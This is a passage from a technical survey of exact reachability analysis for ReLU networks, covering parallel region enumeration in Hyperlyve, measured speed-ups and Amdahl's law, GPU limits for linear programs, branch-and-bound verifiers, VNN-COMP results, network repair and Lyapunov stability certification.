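3. Take a region from the queue. For each facet that isn't part of the parent's boundary, switch every neuron whose hyperplane contains that facet.
4. Skip the new pattern if the local record already contains it. Otherwise, add it.
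5. Solve an LP to find the largest ball that fits inside the new region. Skip the region if the radius is almost zero.
6. Compute the facets and vertices of the new region with Qhull, a standard program for convex hulls. Put the region in the queue and return to step 3.

The LP in step 5 starts from the solution for the previous region, which usually shortens the calculation because neighbouring regions have most of their inequalities in common. (Read literally, the published pseudocode builds the new region from the facets of the old one, with the crossed facet reversed. That isn't enough. If the search crosses from the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) over its long side, the remaining conditions are x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which describe an unbounded region. The sides x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 of the parent square were redundant for the triangle but are needed now. A correct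 program has to go back to the full list of inequalities.)

A worker doesn't wait for the search to end before passing on its results. It sends each region to a common pool of tasks as soon as it finds it, and any idle worker can then start a search for the following layer inside that region:

```
process(region R of layer k):
    if k is the last hidden layer:
        check R
    otherwise:
        search inside R for regions of layer k + 1
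        send each one to the pool as soon as it appears
```

In the example with six regions, the first layer divides the square into quarters. Once the first worker has found the upper right quarter, a second worker can start searching it while the first is still crossing into the others. The second worker finds the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and returns two triangles. It never crosses x₁ = 0, because that line is part of the quarter's boundary. The worker that receives the upper left quarter will find the two triangles there.

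Hyperlyve checks the regions of the last layer as they appear. The conditions for stability apply to each region separately, so these checks also run in parallel. The program can also skip the checks and return only the list of regions with their inequalities.

Only one worker searches inside a given parent. In the first layer, the only parent is the whole input set, and all other work depends on the regions found there. Hyperlyve samples points spread evenly over the input set to give the pool some first-layer regions to start with. But a network with a single hidden layer has only one search, so the other workers can only check its results. A shared pool of split sets avoids this because a cut at the first neuron already creates work for a second worker.

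Because Hyperlyve works layer by layer, it also builds some regions several times. It processes a region again in each later layer, even if no neuron there cuts it. Yarbrough and colleagues include this in their worst-case estimate, in which the first of L layers creates all the regions and the program has to build each one L times. For ACAS Xu, that would be six times.

### Linear programs on graphics processors

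All of these schemes give different tasks to workers that run independently, as CPU cores do. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that run in groups. The threads in a group (32 on Nvidia's GPUs) carry out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. If some threads need an extra step, the others in the group wait.

Testing a neuron at the vertices of many regions is well suited to batch processing, and Berzins' edge subdivision uses this. Yarbrough and colleagues note that, even without a GPU, passing a batch of vertices through the network is generally faster than solving a set of linear programs.

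The simplex method solves an LP by moving from one vertex of the feasible set to a better one until it can't improve any further. Each move depends on the one before, and the number of moves varies from LP to LP. Suppose each of 32 threads in a group solves one LP, and 31 of the LPs need ten moves while the last needs 100. The whole group is occupied for 100 moves, so only 410 of the 3,200 available thread steps do useful work. Some stars have also been through more cuts than others, so their LPs have different numbers of inequalities and don't fit neatly into one array.

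Using the whole GPU to solve one LP at a time doesn't help either. In ACAS Xu, an LP has five variables and at most 310 inequalities, far too few to occupy thousands of arithmetic units. Other LP methods mostly multiply matrices by vectors, which suits a GPU better, but they approach the optimum gradually. If the largest pre-activation is very close to zero, an approximate solution can't determine its sign.

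The programs in this section that depend on LPs run on CPUs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists nnenum as a CPU program that uses GLPK, a free LP solver, or, optionally, the commercial solver Gurobi. Hyperlyve uses no GPU because it solves an LP for every newly found pattern and then runs Qhull, and the amount of work Qhull does also varies from region to region.

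Parts of these methods could still run on a GPU. The zonotope test in nnenum bounds a neuron by adding up one term per coefficient, so a GPU could apply it to many stars at once and leave only the undecided neurons to an LP solver on the CPU. Cutting a face lattice would be harder to do on a GPU because the number of faces and links varies between regions.

Verifiers that answer yes-or-no questions are easier to run on GPUs, because many of them bound the outputs with linear functions that they pass from layer to layer, which is mostly matrix multiplication. These bounds don't produce the exact output pieces, however. In their comparison, Yarbrough and colleagues gave a GPU to the programs that use α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this kind.

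A cluster of ordinary computers suits the exact methods better, since each machine can solve its own LPs without waiting for the others. Every machine needs a copy of the network, which for ACAS Xu has about 13,300 weights and biases and takes up roughly 106 kB. After that, the machines only have to exchange unfinished stars. Wu and colleagues tried something similar with Marabou in a preliminary experiment on a large cloud platform in 2020.

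A machine that checks a property can return just "safe" or one violation, but to assemble the whole reachable set, each machine has to return every piece it computes. For the Property 2 example, with 484,555 paths, up to 310 inequalities per star and five outputs, the pieces could total about 7 GB.

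## Measured speed-ups and what limits them

Authors use "speed-up" for two ratios. The first is a program's time on one core divided by its time on several, which measures how well the work divides among cores. The second is one program's time divided by another's, which reflects differences in algorithm, programming language and machine as well as in the number of cores. Below, "speed-up" means the first ratio.

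A reported speed-up can combine the effects of the algorithm and the hardware. When Tran and colleagues tested Property 3 on the ACAS Xu network N2,8, star sets on one core were only 0.83 times as fast as Reluplex, but on 90 cores they were 21 times as fast. Moving from one core to 90 made the star-set program 25.5 times as fast, so its whole advantage over Reluplex came from the extra cores.

### The same program on more cores

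Few papers report times for several core counts. These are the main measurements:

| Method and problem | Time on one core (s) | Cores | Time (s) | Speed-up | Speed-up per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 layer-at-once method, 49 neurons | 1,237.9 | 4 | 704.9 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| Polytopes, digit network with 141 neurons | 243.6 | 2 | 153.3 | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| Polytopes, digit network with 141 neurons | 243.6 | 4 | 142.1 | 1.71 | 0.43 |
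| Polytopes, digit network with 250 neurons | 684.6 | 2 | 328.5 | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| Polytopes, digit network with 250 neurons | 684.6 | 4 | 222.8 | 3.07 | 0.77 |
| Star sets, ACAS Xu N2,8, Property 3 | 790.1 | 10 | 80.5 | 9.82 | 0.98 |
| Star sets, ACAS Xu N2,8, Property 3 | 790.1 | 90 | 31.0 | 25.5 | 0.28 |

The first row comes from Xiang and colleagues, who ran their small random network again with parallel computing. The polytope rows come from the 2019 experiments of Tran and colleagues, who tested classifiers for 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. Although these networks have 784 inputs, only seven pixels of one image varied, each by up to 0.7, so the input set has seven dimensions. A third network, with 1,000 neurons, exceeded the ten-minute limit. (The limit can't have applied to the 250-neuron network, whose run on one core took more than eleven minutes.)

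In the same paper, Tran and colleagues write that the computation time "diminishes linearly with the number of processors". If this means that four cores need a quarter of the time, the two digit networks should have taken 61 and 171 seconds. The larger one came fairly close, at 223 seconds. The smaller one took 142 seconds, only 11 seconds less than on two cores. The program that merges polytopes into boxes partway through gained even less from four cores, with speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.6. This may be because merging can't start until all the polytopes of a layer are ready.

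Tran and colleagues also plot the time for Property 3 on the ACAS Xu network N2,9 with up to 32 cores. They call the reduction significant, but the vertical axis runs only from 800 to 2,200 seconds, so the slowest run took at most 2.75 times as long as the fastest. Dividing the work perfectly among 32 cores would make the program 32 times faster.

Star sets did much better on a similar problem, with a speed-up of 9.8 on ten cores. Both programs use the same parallel loop in every layer, so the loop alone can't explain the difference. Operations on plain polytopes may be the cause, because their running times vary widely and they need more memory. But the experiments used different networks and machines, so this explanation is uncertain. Star sets also gained less beyond ten cores. With nine times as many cores, the program ran only 2.6 times faster than it did on ten.

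In their main text, Bak and colleagues report only how many ACAS Xu cases nnenum solves within ten minutes. A speed-up can't be calculated from these counts, because a case that needs 11 minutes on one thread and a case that needs an hour both count as unsolved, and both count as solved once they take less than ten minutes.

The evidence on Marabou is weak. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the speed-up appears to be below one on Properties 3 and 4, but they used the default settings.

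Speed-ups are hard to interpret when a program stops at the first violation. Suppose each half of the input set takes 100 seconds to analyse, and the only violation turns up one second into the second half. One worker that starts with the first half needs 101 seconds, while two workers need one second. The speed-up is 101 on two cores, but only because the second worker happens to start near the violation. If the violation turns up one second into the first half, the speed-up is 1. The measurements in the table avoid this problem because those programs computed the whole reachable set.

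### What counts as a core

Some of the core counts include hardware threads. Many processors run two threads on each physical core, which share its arithmetic units. A second thread can use the units while the first waits for data, but it adds much less speed than a second core would.

Xiang and colleagues describe their Intel i5-4200U as a "4 core CPU", but it has two physical cores with two threads each. Their speed-up of 1.76 is therefore good, though it would be poor for four cores. The star-set experiment used an Amazon cloud machine with 96 "cores", but these are threads, two per physical core, so 90 workers shared 48 physical cores. This explains some of the loss of efficiency between ten and 90 workers, though even 48 cores should allow a speed-up well above 25.5. Bak and colleagues report that their laptop has six physical cores and runs 12 threads.

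Clock speed also matters, because many processors run faster when only one core is busy. If a chip runs one busy core at 4 GHz but slows to 3.5 GHz when four are busy, dividing the work perfectly gives a speed-up of 3.5 instead of 4. None of the papers on these experiments list clock speeds during the runs.

### Amdahl's law

A program's speed-up is limited by the part of its work that only one processor can do. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, divides the work into a serial share s, which runs on one processor, and a remainder that divides perfectly among p processors. If the program takes one unit of time on a single processor, it takes s + (1 − s)/p on p processors, so the speed-up is

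S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/p).

As p grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. A program with a serial share of 10% can run at most ten times faster, however many processors it has.

Solving the formula for s gives the serial share that a measured speed-up implies:

s = (1/S − 1/p)/(1 − 1/p).

If the law describes a program well, every core count should give about the same s. Here it doesn't:

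| Problem | Cores | Implied serial share |
|---|---|---|
| Digit network with 141 neurons | 2 | 26% |
| Digit network with 141 neurons | 4 | 44% |
| Digit network with 250 neurons | 2 | −4% |
| Digit network with 250 neurons | 4 | 10% |
| ACAS Xu N2,8 with star sets | 10 | 0.2% |
| ACAS Xu N2,8 with star sets | 90 | 2.8% |

With a serial share of 26%, the smaller digit network should have taken 108 seconds on four cores, but it took 142. With a serial share of 0.2%, star sets should have needed about 10 seconds on 90 cores, but they needed 31. The negative share, which is impossible, results from a speed-up slightly above two on two cores. This can happen if running times vary from run to run or if two cores together have more fast cache memory than one. Tran and colleagues report only one time for each setting, so we can't tell how much the times vary.

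The implied share increases with the number of cores in all three cases. One reason is that the law assumes all work is either serial or fully parallel, while much of the work in exact analysis is only partly parallel. For example, a layer that receives ten sets can occupy only ten workers, even if 90 are available.

Suppose an analysis takes 100 seconds on one core. The first layer takes one second and receives a single set. The second takes nine seconds and receives ten equal sets. The remaining layers take 90 seconds and always have enough sets to keep every worker busy. Ten workers need 1 + 0.9 + 9 = 10.9 seconds, which implies a serial share of 1%. Ninety workers need 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9 seconds, which implies 1.8%. The implied share rises even though the program is the same, because 80 of the 90 workers are idle during the second layer.

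A test on a few cores can therefore overestimate the speed-up on many cores, and the limit depends on the problem. Analysing a larger input set usually produces more sets in each layer, which can keep more workers busy.

### Slow sets

Another cause is uneven work within a layer. Suppose a layer takes w seconds on one core and its slowest set takes l seconds. If every free worker immediately takes the next waiting set, p workers finish the layer in at most w/p + l seconds. They also need at least l seconds, because only one worker can process the slowest set. Adding up all the layers gives

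L ≤ time on p cores ≤ T/p + L,

where T is the time on one core and L is the sum of the slowest sets' times, one set from each layer.

This lets us estimate how uneven the work would have to be to explain the measurements. On four cores, T/p for the smaller digit network is 61 seconds, but the program took 142. If uneven sets caused the whole loss, L was at least 81 seconds, and the slowest sets from each of the six layers together made up about a third of all the work. The program would then take at least 81 seconds on any number of cores, which would limit its speed-up to about 3.

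For star sets, the run on 90 cores implies that L is between 22 and 31 seconds. This range also fits the nearly perfect result on ten cores. If L is 25 seconds, the formula allows any time between 79 and 104 seconds on ten cores, and the measured time was 80.5. With ten workers, a slow set hardly delays the run if it is started early enough, because the other workers have many sets to process in the meantime. A fixed amount of slow work can therefore explain both measurements, which a fixed serial share could not.

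Tran and colleagues usually measured more than half of the total time in the last two layers, which also have the most sets to process in parallel. But a single slow set there can cause a long wait. Parallelising the earlier layers matters too, because if the last two layers took 60% of the time and only they ran in parallel, the speed-up would stay below 1/0.4 = 2.5.

The shared queue in nnenum should avoid most of this waiting, especially when a few sets contain most of the regions. Testing this would require nnenum's times on the same safe cases with one, two, four and more threads.

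### Start-up, copying and memory

Starting the workers takes time regardless of how much work follows. On the smaller digit network, with the input set divided into parts, the interval method of Tran and colleagues took 0.27 seconds on one core, 0.72 on two and 0.78 on four, so starting the workers in Matlab must have taken less than a second.

This overhead makes parallel computing pointless for an analysis that takes a quarter of a second. It hardly matters for the exact analysis of the same network, which took 81 seconds longer on four cores than it would have if the work had been divided perfectly.

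Start-up time matters more when a program is fast, because it takes up a larger share of the run. Bak and colleagues report that nnenum needs about 0.6 seconds to start Python and begin running its script. With that delay, a case with six seconds of perfectly divisible work would take 6.6 seconds on one core and 1.1 seconds on 12, a speed-up of 6. Adding more cores could not raise the speed-up above 11. Many ACAS Xu cases are that short, so an average over all cases can hide good scaling on the long ones.

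Copying data between processes could also explain part of the loss. It takes longer with more workers and more sets, so it would also make the implied serial share increase with the number of cores. Yang and colleagues changed their algorithm because copying was so slow. The interval method doesn't help to estimate the exact method's copying time, because it copies only boxes, while the exact method copies polytopes with long lists of inequalities. Distinguishing the effect of copying from that of slow sets would require recording how long each worker computes, waits and copies, because the total times combine them.

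Running out of memory can also stop a parallel run, as happened when Tran and colleagues varied all 784 pixels of a digit image over too wide a range. Using more machines could help because each adds memory, but running more workers on the same machine would not have. If the program keeps every set, the total memory must still grow with the number of sets.

### Hyperlyve against two other programs

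The largest recent improvement comes from a comparison between programs. Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve, RPM and Relucent on a machine with a 64-core AMD processor and a limit of one hour. Each program had to list all the regions of a network within a given input set, together with their inequalities. The times are in seconds:

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
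|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov | 3 | 48 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov | 6 | 24 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
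| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

Hyperlyve was the only program to finish the two networks with the most regions. It was slower than RPM on L-Index and LunarLander, and slower than Relucent on SIS6. These three networks have fewer than a thousand regions each, and Hyperlyve took 4.6 seconds on all of them. That suggests a fixed overhead of about that length, even though the published times exclude starting the process and compiling the code. These times are therefore a poor measure of how fast Hyperlyve lists regions.

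Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as "over 150 times faster than competing tools". This figure compares it with Relucent, the slower of the two other tools, on the ACAS Xu network. On the same network, Hyperlyve was 44 times faster than RPM. On the Stanford Bunny network, a model of a three-dimensional shape, it was 19 times faster than RPM and 14 times faster than Relucent. Because of timeouts, only lower bounds on the speed-up are available for TaxiNet (46 times) and Rejoin (3.8 times).

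The comparison doesn't show how much of the 44-fold speed-up comes from Hyperlyve's 64 cores. If RPM ran on a single core and Hyperlyve kept all 64 busy, the extra cores could explain all of it. Hyperlyve would then have used 64 · 8.0 = 512 seconds of processor time, compared with RPM's 350. But if about 4.6 of Hyperlyve's 8.0 seconds were fixed overhead, it listed the regions in 3.4 seconds. That is about 103 times as fast as RPM, which is more than 64 cores alone could explain.

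Parallelism can account for at most a factor of 64 in the 152-fold speed-up over Relucent, even if Relucent ran on one core. A better algorithm or implementation must therefore contribute at least a factor of 2.4. One likely reason is that Relucent solves many more LPs per region.

Running Hyperlyve on one core would separate the two effects, and running it on 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cores would show when adding cores stops helping. The paper gives no times for different numbers of cores. It describes the search as "embarrassingly parallel", which means workers can run without communicating, but some tasks can still take longer than others. The Rejoin network would be a good test case because it has only two hidden layers and a single worker searches the first.

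Hyperlyve's developers produced all of these figures and ran the competing programs themselves. This is normal for a new tool, but developers usually know how to configure their own program better than a competitor's. The table also omits which ACAS Xu network and input box were used, so the 39,835 regions are hard to compare with the counts from Properties 1 to 4.

### How much larger a problem can be

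If each additional neuron doubles the number of regions, 64 fully used processors can analyse only six more neurons than one processor in the same time, because 2⁶ = 64. At the measured speed-up of 25.5, the 90-core machine can analyse between four and five more neurons. A cluster with a million processors could analyse only about 20 more.

The outlook is better if the number of regions grows like mᵈ, as in the average-case theory of Hanin and Rolnick. With five inputs, 64 times as many regions correspond to 2.3 times as many neurons, so a network could grow from 300 neurons to about 690. The same arithmetic applies to the size of the input box if the regions are spread evenly:

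| Inputs that vary | How much longer each side can be with 64 processors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times |
| 5 | 2.3 times |
| 8 | 1.7 times |
| 784 | 1.005 times |

With 64 processors, exact analysis can therefore cover a useful range of situations instead of a narrow one for control systems with a handful of inputs, but it extends the range by only half a percent for images in which every pixel varies.

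Excluding fixed overhead, Hyperlyve listed about 6,800 regions per second on the Rejoin network. At that rate, it would take 34 days to list the 20 billion regions that Hanin and Rolnick's formula allows for a network the size of ACAS Xu. With ten times as many machines and perfect scaling, it would take about three and a half days. No practical number of machines could list the 10³⁸ regions allowed by the product bound.

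Rejoin has eight inputs, 512 neurons and 6,370,164 regions, the largest published count from a complete enumeration by the programs described here. Some of the networks that Gaines and Bi searched may have had more regions, but they report only averages, the highest of which is five million. Their largest searches used up to 384 processor-hours, while Hyperlyve used about 17 on Rejoin. The networks and input sets differ, but a gap this large is further evidence that Hyperlyve gains from more than its number of cores.

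Depth-first search doesn't keep a list of regions, so it can pass through far more of them than a program could comfortably store. For Property 7 of ACAS Xu, whose input set is the network's entire input space, Bak and colleagues report that nnenum followed hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. It then stopped, so the enumeration was incomplete.

Exact analysis has also worked on networks with many more neurons or inputs when the input set was small enough. The exact star method analysed VGG19, which has about 15 million ReLU neurons, but only for inputs along a short line segment. It also allowed all 784 pixels of a digit image to vary at once, but only for a small network and tiny changes. No experiment described here combines a large network, many inputs and a wide input range.

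## What an exact set proves, and when a yes-or-no check is enough

Listing every region takes a long time even on many processors. It is worthwhile only if the whole reachable set lets us answer questions that a yes-or-no check can't, or if one long computation replaces many shorter ones.

### Several questions about the same inputs

Checking a property against a finished reachable set takes little time. When Tran and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu in 2019, computing the set took between 249 and 4,636 seconds, while checking a property took less than three seconds. Checking a second property with the same inputs would have added less than 0.2% to the running time.

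A 2020 comparison by Yang and colleagues shows what this saves. They ran their face-lattice method alongside ReluVal, a complete verifier that bounds the outputs with intervals and keeps dividing the input box until the bounds are tight enough. For Property 1 on all 45 networks, ReluVal took 467 seconds and the face-lattice method took 31,312. For Property 2, ReluVal took 28,019 seconds and the face-lattice method took 255. Those 255 seconds can't include computing the reachable sets, which are the same for both properties, so it is fairer to compare the totals. ReluVal took 28,486 seconds in total and the face-lattice method took 31,567, so the two were about equally fast. With a third property on the same box, the face-lattice method would probably have been faster overall.

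However, among the first four properties, only 1 and 2 share an input box. Reuse matters more when engineers don't know all their questions in advance or want to look at the set before deciding what to ask.

The exact set can also answer questions that the range of each output cannot. Tran and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock, a tool that computes output ranges, on the ACAS Xu network N2,9 and the inputs of Property 4. Sherlock's ranges are enough to prove Property 4 itself. The score for "clear of conflict" is at least 14.947 and the score for "strong left" is at most 1.2634, so "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score.

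Tran and colleagues then made up a different unsafe set, in which the score for "strong right" is between 15.03 and 15.04 and the score for "strong left" is between 1.22 and 1.24. (They print the last two limits in the wrong order, which would make the unsafe set empty.) Sherlock's ranges for these scores are 15.0195 to 15.0735 and 1.1817 to 1.2634, so they can't rule out an unsafe output. The exact set consists of 16 polytopes, and none of them touches the unsafe set, which proves the network safe.

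The ranges fail here because they treat each output separately and lose the relation between the two scores. But a complete verifier could also handle this case, because whether the network can reach the unsafe set is still a yes-or-no question. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on ranges, but only a weak reason to compute the whole set.

### All the unsafe inputs, and repair

When a property fails, a complete verifier usually returns one input that violates it. An exact method can return every such input. For Property 2 on the network N1,2, for example, Yang and colleagues found 104 polytopes of violating inputs.

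For example, the violations of Property 2 turned out to be acceptable, but a single violating input can't show whether the others are equally harmless. With the full list of polytopes, an engineer can see which distances, angles and speeds are affected. An aircraft could also check during flight whether its current situation lies in one of the 104 polytopes, which only requires testing linear inequalities.

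To build this list by repeatedly searching for violations, a verifier would have to exclude the whole activation region around each one it finds, which is a large part of what the exact method does. Excluding one point at a time would never finish, because the violating inputs usually fill whole regions.

Yang and colleagues use the violating inputs to repair networks. Their method, from *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, repeats the following steps:

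1. Compute all inputs that violate one of the safety properties.
2. If there are none and the network still performs well enough, stop.
3. Otherwise, add representative examples from the unsafe regions to the training data.
4. Retrain the network and return to step 1.

Yang and colleagues tried the repair method on a controller for aircraft collision avoidance and on one that lands a rocket. They report that it repaired every network they tested with a negligible loss of performance. Performance means accuracy on test data for a classifier, and average reward over a number of test runs for a network trained by reinforcement learning. According to the abstract of their Veritex paper, repair also works without the original training data.

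They compare this with two other approaches. One changes the weights to correct individual violations, which can leave other unsafe regions untouched. The other trains the network against an over-approximation of its outputs. If the over-approximation is loose, training targets violations that don't exist, which can reduce accuracy.

Retraining may fail to remove a violation or may create a new one elsewhere, so the method has to analyse the network again in every round. The last analysis proves safety, and a complete verifier could also provide that proof. The exact method's particular contribution is the choice of training examples. This choice requires all the unsafe inputs but not the safe part of the reachable set, which is why Yang and colleagues could skip safe pieces.

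### Stability, one region at a time

Hyperlyve uses the regions for a different kind of proof, which shows that a system is stable. Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network V as a Lyapunov function, then check in each region that V is positive away from the equilibrium and decreases as the system moves.

Within a region, V is affine, so its smallest value is at a vertex. The program can therefore check that V is positive by evaluating it at the vertices. To check that V decreases, let f(x) be the direction and speed in which the system moves from state x, and let g be the gradient of V, which is constant in the region. The condition is then

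g·f(x) < 0

at every point of the region. One of their test systems moves according to f(x) = (−x₁ + x₁x₂, −x₂). In a region with gradient (g₁, g₂), the condition is g₁(−x₁ + x₁x₂) − g₂x₂ < 0. The network has dropped out of the problem except for the two numbers g₁ and g₂. The function f is still nonlinear, so Hyperlyve computes upper bounds on g·f(x) and divides the region further if they are too loose.

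If a region fails a test, the program returns a violating point and uses it for further training. In one attempt on this system, a network with eight neurons had 16 regions, 10 of which contained violations.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with three other methods for finding and certifying such functions. For a pendulum controlled by a neural network, Hyperlyve took 11 seconds and the fastest of the other methods took 318. A method based on α,β-CROWN took 395 seconds to prepare the problem and another 200 for certification. Hyperlyve also certified an epidemic model with ten state variables in 77 seconds. On the same kind of model with three or four variables, a tool called FOSSIL was at least about twice as fast as Hyperlyve. Only Hyperlyve succeeded on a robot arm with two joints, but it took 3,194 of the 3,600 seconds allowed.

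These times don't isolate the effect of working region by region, because each program trained its own function, with a different architecture. The times are also averages over successful runs only. Still, Yarbrough and colleagues give a plausible reason for the advantage. A verifier that treats the whole input set at once has to bound the network and the system together, so the errors in the two bounds add up, whereas Hyperlyve only has to bound the system.

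The certified functions had at most 48 neurons and 10,868 regions, so listing the regions was easy. The proof uses the activation regions and their affine maps, which exact analysis produces as intermediate results, but it doesn't use the reachable set of V.

### How branch and bound avoids most regions

Most complete verifiers use some form of branch and bound, which divides the problem only where a cheaper method fails:

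1. Bound the outputs over the input set with an over-approximation.
2. If the bounds rule out every unsafe output, this part is finished.
3. Otherwise, try some inputs. If one gives an unsafe output, stop and report it.
4. If the answer is still open, split the problem in two, by halving the range of an input or by fixing the sign of a neuron. Return to step 1 for each half.

Take the earlier network whose outputs form a V-shaped band, with |y₁| ≤ 0.25 and y₂ ≥ 1.5 as the unsafe outputs. No convex over-approximation of the whole set can prove it safe, so the program has to split. Suppose it fixes the sign of the first neuron, which divides the square at x₁ = 0. On the right half, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = 0, so

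y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + h₃.

The program has not determined the sign of the third neuron, but it has computed that h₃ is at most 1. An unsafe output requires x₁ ≤ 0.25, which limits y₂ to at most 1.25, so the right half is safe. The left half is safe by symmetry. The proof needed only two parts, although the square has four activation regions.

The difference grows quickly in larger networks. If h₃ were the average of 50 neurons ReLU(x₂ − t), each with a different t between 0 and 1, the square would have 102 regions. The average would be at most 1, so branch and bound would still need only two parts.

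If every output with y₂ ≥ 1.5 were unsafe, the program could stop even earlier. The corner (1, 1) gives y₂ = 2, so testing that one input is enough to show that the network can produce an unsafe output. An exact method would go on to find both triangles of violating inputs.

The worst case is still exponential. If the bounds are too loose, the program has to keep splitting until it has fixed the sign of almost every neuron, and it then visits about as many regions as an exact method. In Yang and colleagues' 2020 comparison on small benchmark networks, the parallel version of Marabou took 157 seconds on N4, which has one hidden layer and 192,709 output pieces, while the exact face-lattice method took 803 seconds. But on the four deep networks, N11 to N14, Marabou did not finish within ten hours, while the face-lattice method took between 449 and 20,033 seconds. Marabou has changed a great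 deal since then, so these times are weak evidence of how current verifiers perform.

### The verification competition

Every year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on a shared set of problems. A tool gets ten points for each correct answer, with no bonus for speed. It loses 150 for each wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add the scaled scores across benchmarks.

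α,β-CROWN won in 2024 for the fourth year in a row, as Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported. It also won the next two competitions. The table shows the six best tools of 2025, with places from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

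| Tool | Place in 2025 (of 7) | Place in 2026 (of 13) | Approach in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | linear bounds with branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | bounds combined with techniques from logic solvers |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | zonotopes with branch and bound |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | zonotopes, splitting on inputs and neurons |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | star sets, with exact analysis as the last step |
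| nnenum | 6 | 11 | star sets at several levels of approximation |

Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which comes from the same university as nnenum and did not compete in 2025.

None of the leading tools computes the whole reachable set by default. Even NNV, which can, starts by testing sample inputs. If it finds no violation, it uses a rough over-approximation, then a tighter one, and turns to exact analysis only if these fail and the problem is small enough.

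The 2026 benchmarks ranged from ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons, to a vision transformer and the image classifier VGG16, which has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons in its standard form. The overall ranking doesn't show which tools solved the problems on the largest networks. Those problems may also use small input sets, which even the exact star method could handle on VGG16.

The rankings are also only a rough guide to the algorithms themselves. In 2025, nnenum was entered in only 12 of the 25 benchmarks, and a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it isn't entered in. An alternative scoring method would have put it ahead of NNV. Hardware also affects the rankings. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on machines with a GPU, while nnenum ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU. Still, the results show that bounding and splitting works on a much wider range of networks than listing regions does.

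### Merging polytopes into boxes

The 2019 compromise of Tran and colleagues stops splitting when the number of polytopes passes a limit, as described earlier. To merge N polytopes into a smaller number of boxes, the program first puts a box around each one. If l and u are the lower and upper corners of a box, it measures how much two boxes i and j differ by

√(‖lᵢ − lⱼ‖² + ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²),

which is small if they have similar positions and sizes. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the boxes into groups, and one larger box replaces each group. Intervals bound the remaining layers.

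Tran and colleagues measured the loss of precision on their digit classifiers. Each network had a single output, and the image showed a one. These are the results on one core:

| Network | Method | Time (s) | Computed output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 neurons, 6 layers | exact | 243.6 | 0.9099 to 0.9561 |
| 141 neurons, 6 layers | merged boxes | 163.0 | 0 to 2.308 |
| 141 neurons, 6 layers | intervals on a divided input set | 0.27 | 0 to 6.527 |
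| 250 neurons, 5 layers | exact | 684.6 | 0.9901 to 0.9934 |
| 250 neurons, 5 layers | merged boxes | 72.7 | 0.6196 to 1.4329 |
| 250 neurons, 5 layers | intervals on a divided input set | 0.34 | 0.3446 to 2.0788 |

On the smaller network, merging cut the running time by a third but made the range 50 times as wide. On the larger one, the program ran more than nine times faster, and the range became about 250 times as wide. Whether the wider range is acceptable depends on the property being checked. If the predicted digit is the whole number nearest to the output, the larger network's range of 0.62 to 1.43 still proves that it recognises the one, while the smaller network's range of 0 to 2.3 doesn't. Tran and colleagues likewise count the larger network as proved and the smaller as undecided.

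On a third network, with 1,000 neurons in two layers, both the exact method and the merging method ran out of time. Interval analysis on a divided input set took 9.6 seconds and gave a range from 0.906 to 1.141, which is enough for a proof. Interval errors grow from layer to layer, so they stay small in a network this shallow.

The merging method stops splitting based on the number of polytopes, regardless of the property being checked. It may therefore spend time computing exact pieces far from the unsafe set, then lose precision near it, where precision matters most. Branch and bound concentrates computation where it is needed to check the property. Merging makes more sense for someone who wants the whole output set and can accept an approximation.

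### What "exact" means on a computer

Rounding can make a program's answer wrong even if its method is exact in theory. It may explain a wrong answer from Reluplex that Yang and colleagues found in their 2020 comparison, though they don't identify the cause and it could be a programming error. Reluplex reported that an input violated Property 2 on a network they label 17. A violation requires "clear of conflict" to have the highest score, but it had the lowest, at −0.00, while the other actions scored 0.30, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20.

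A false "safe" is more dangerous than a false violation, which is easy to catch by running the network on the reported input, because a "safe" result gives no input to try. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers can make this error in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that refute a complete verifier's claims that a given network is robust. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results, although an incomplete verifier should never call an unsafe network safe.

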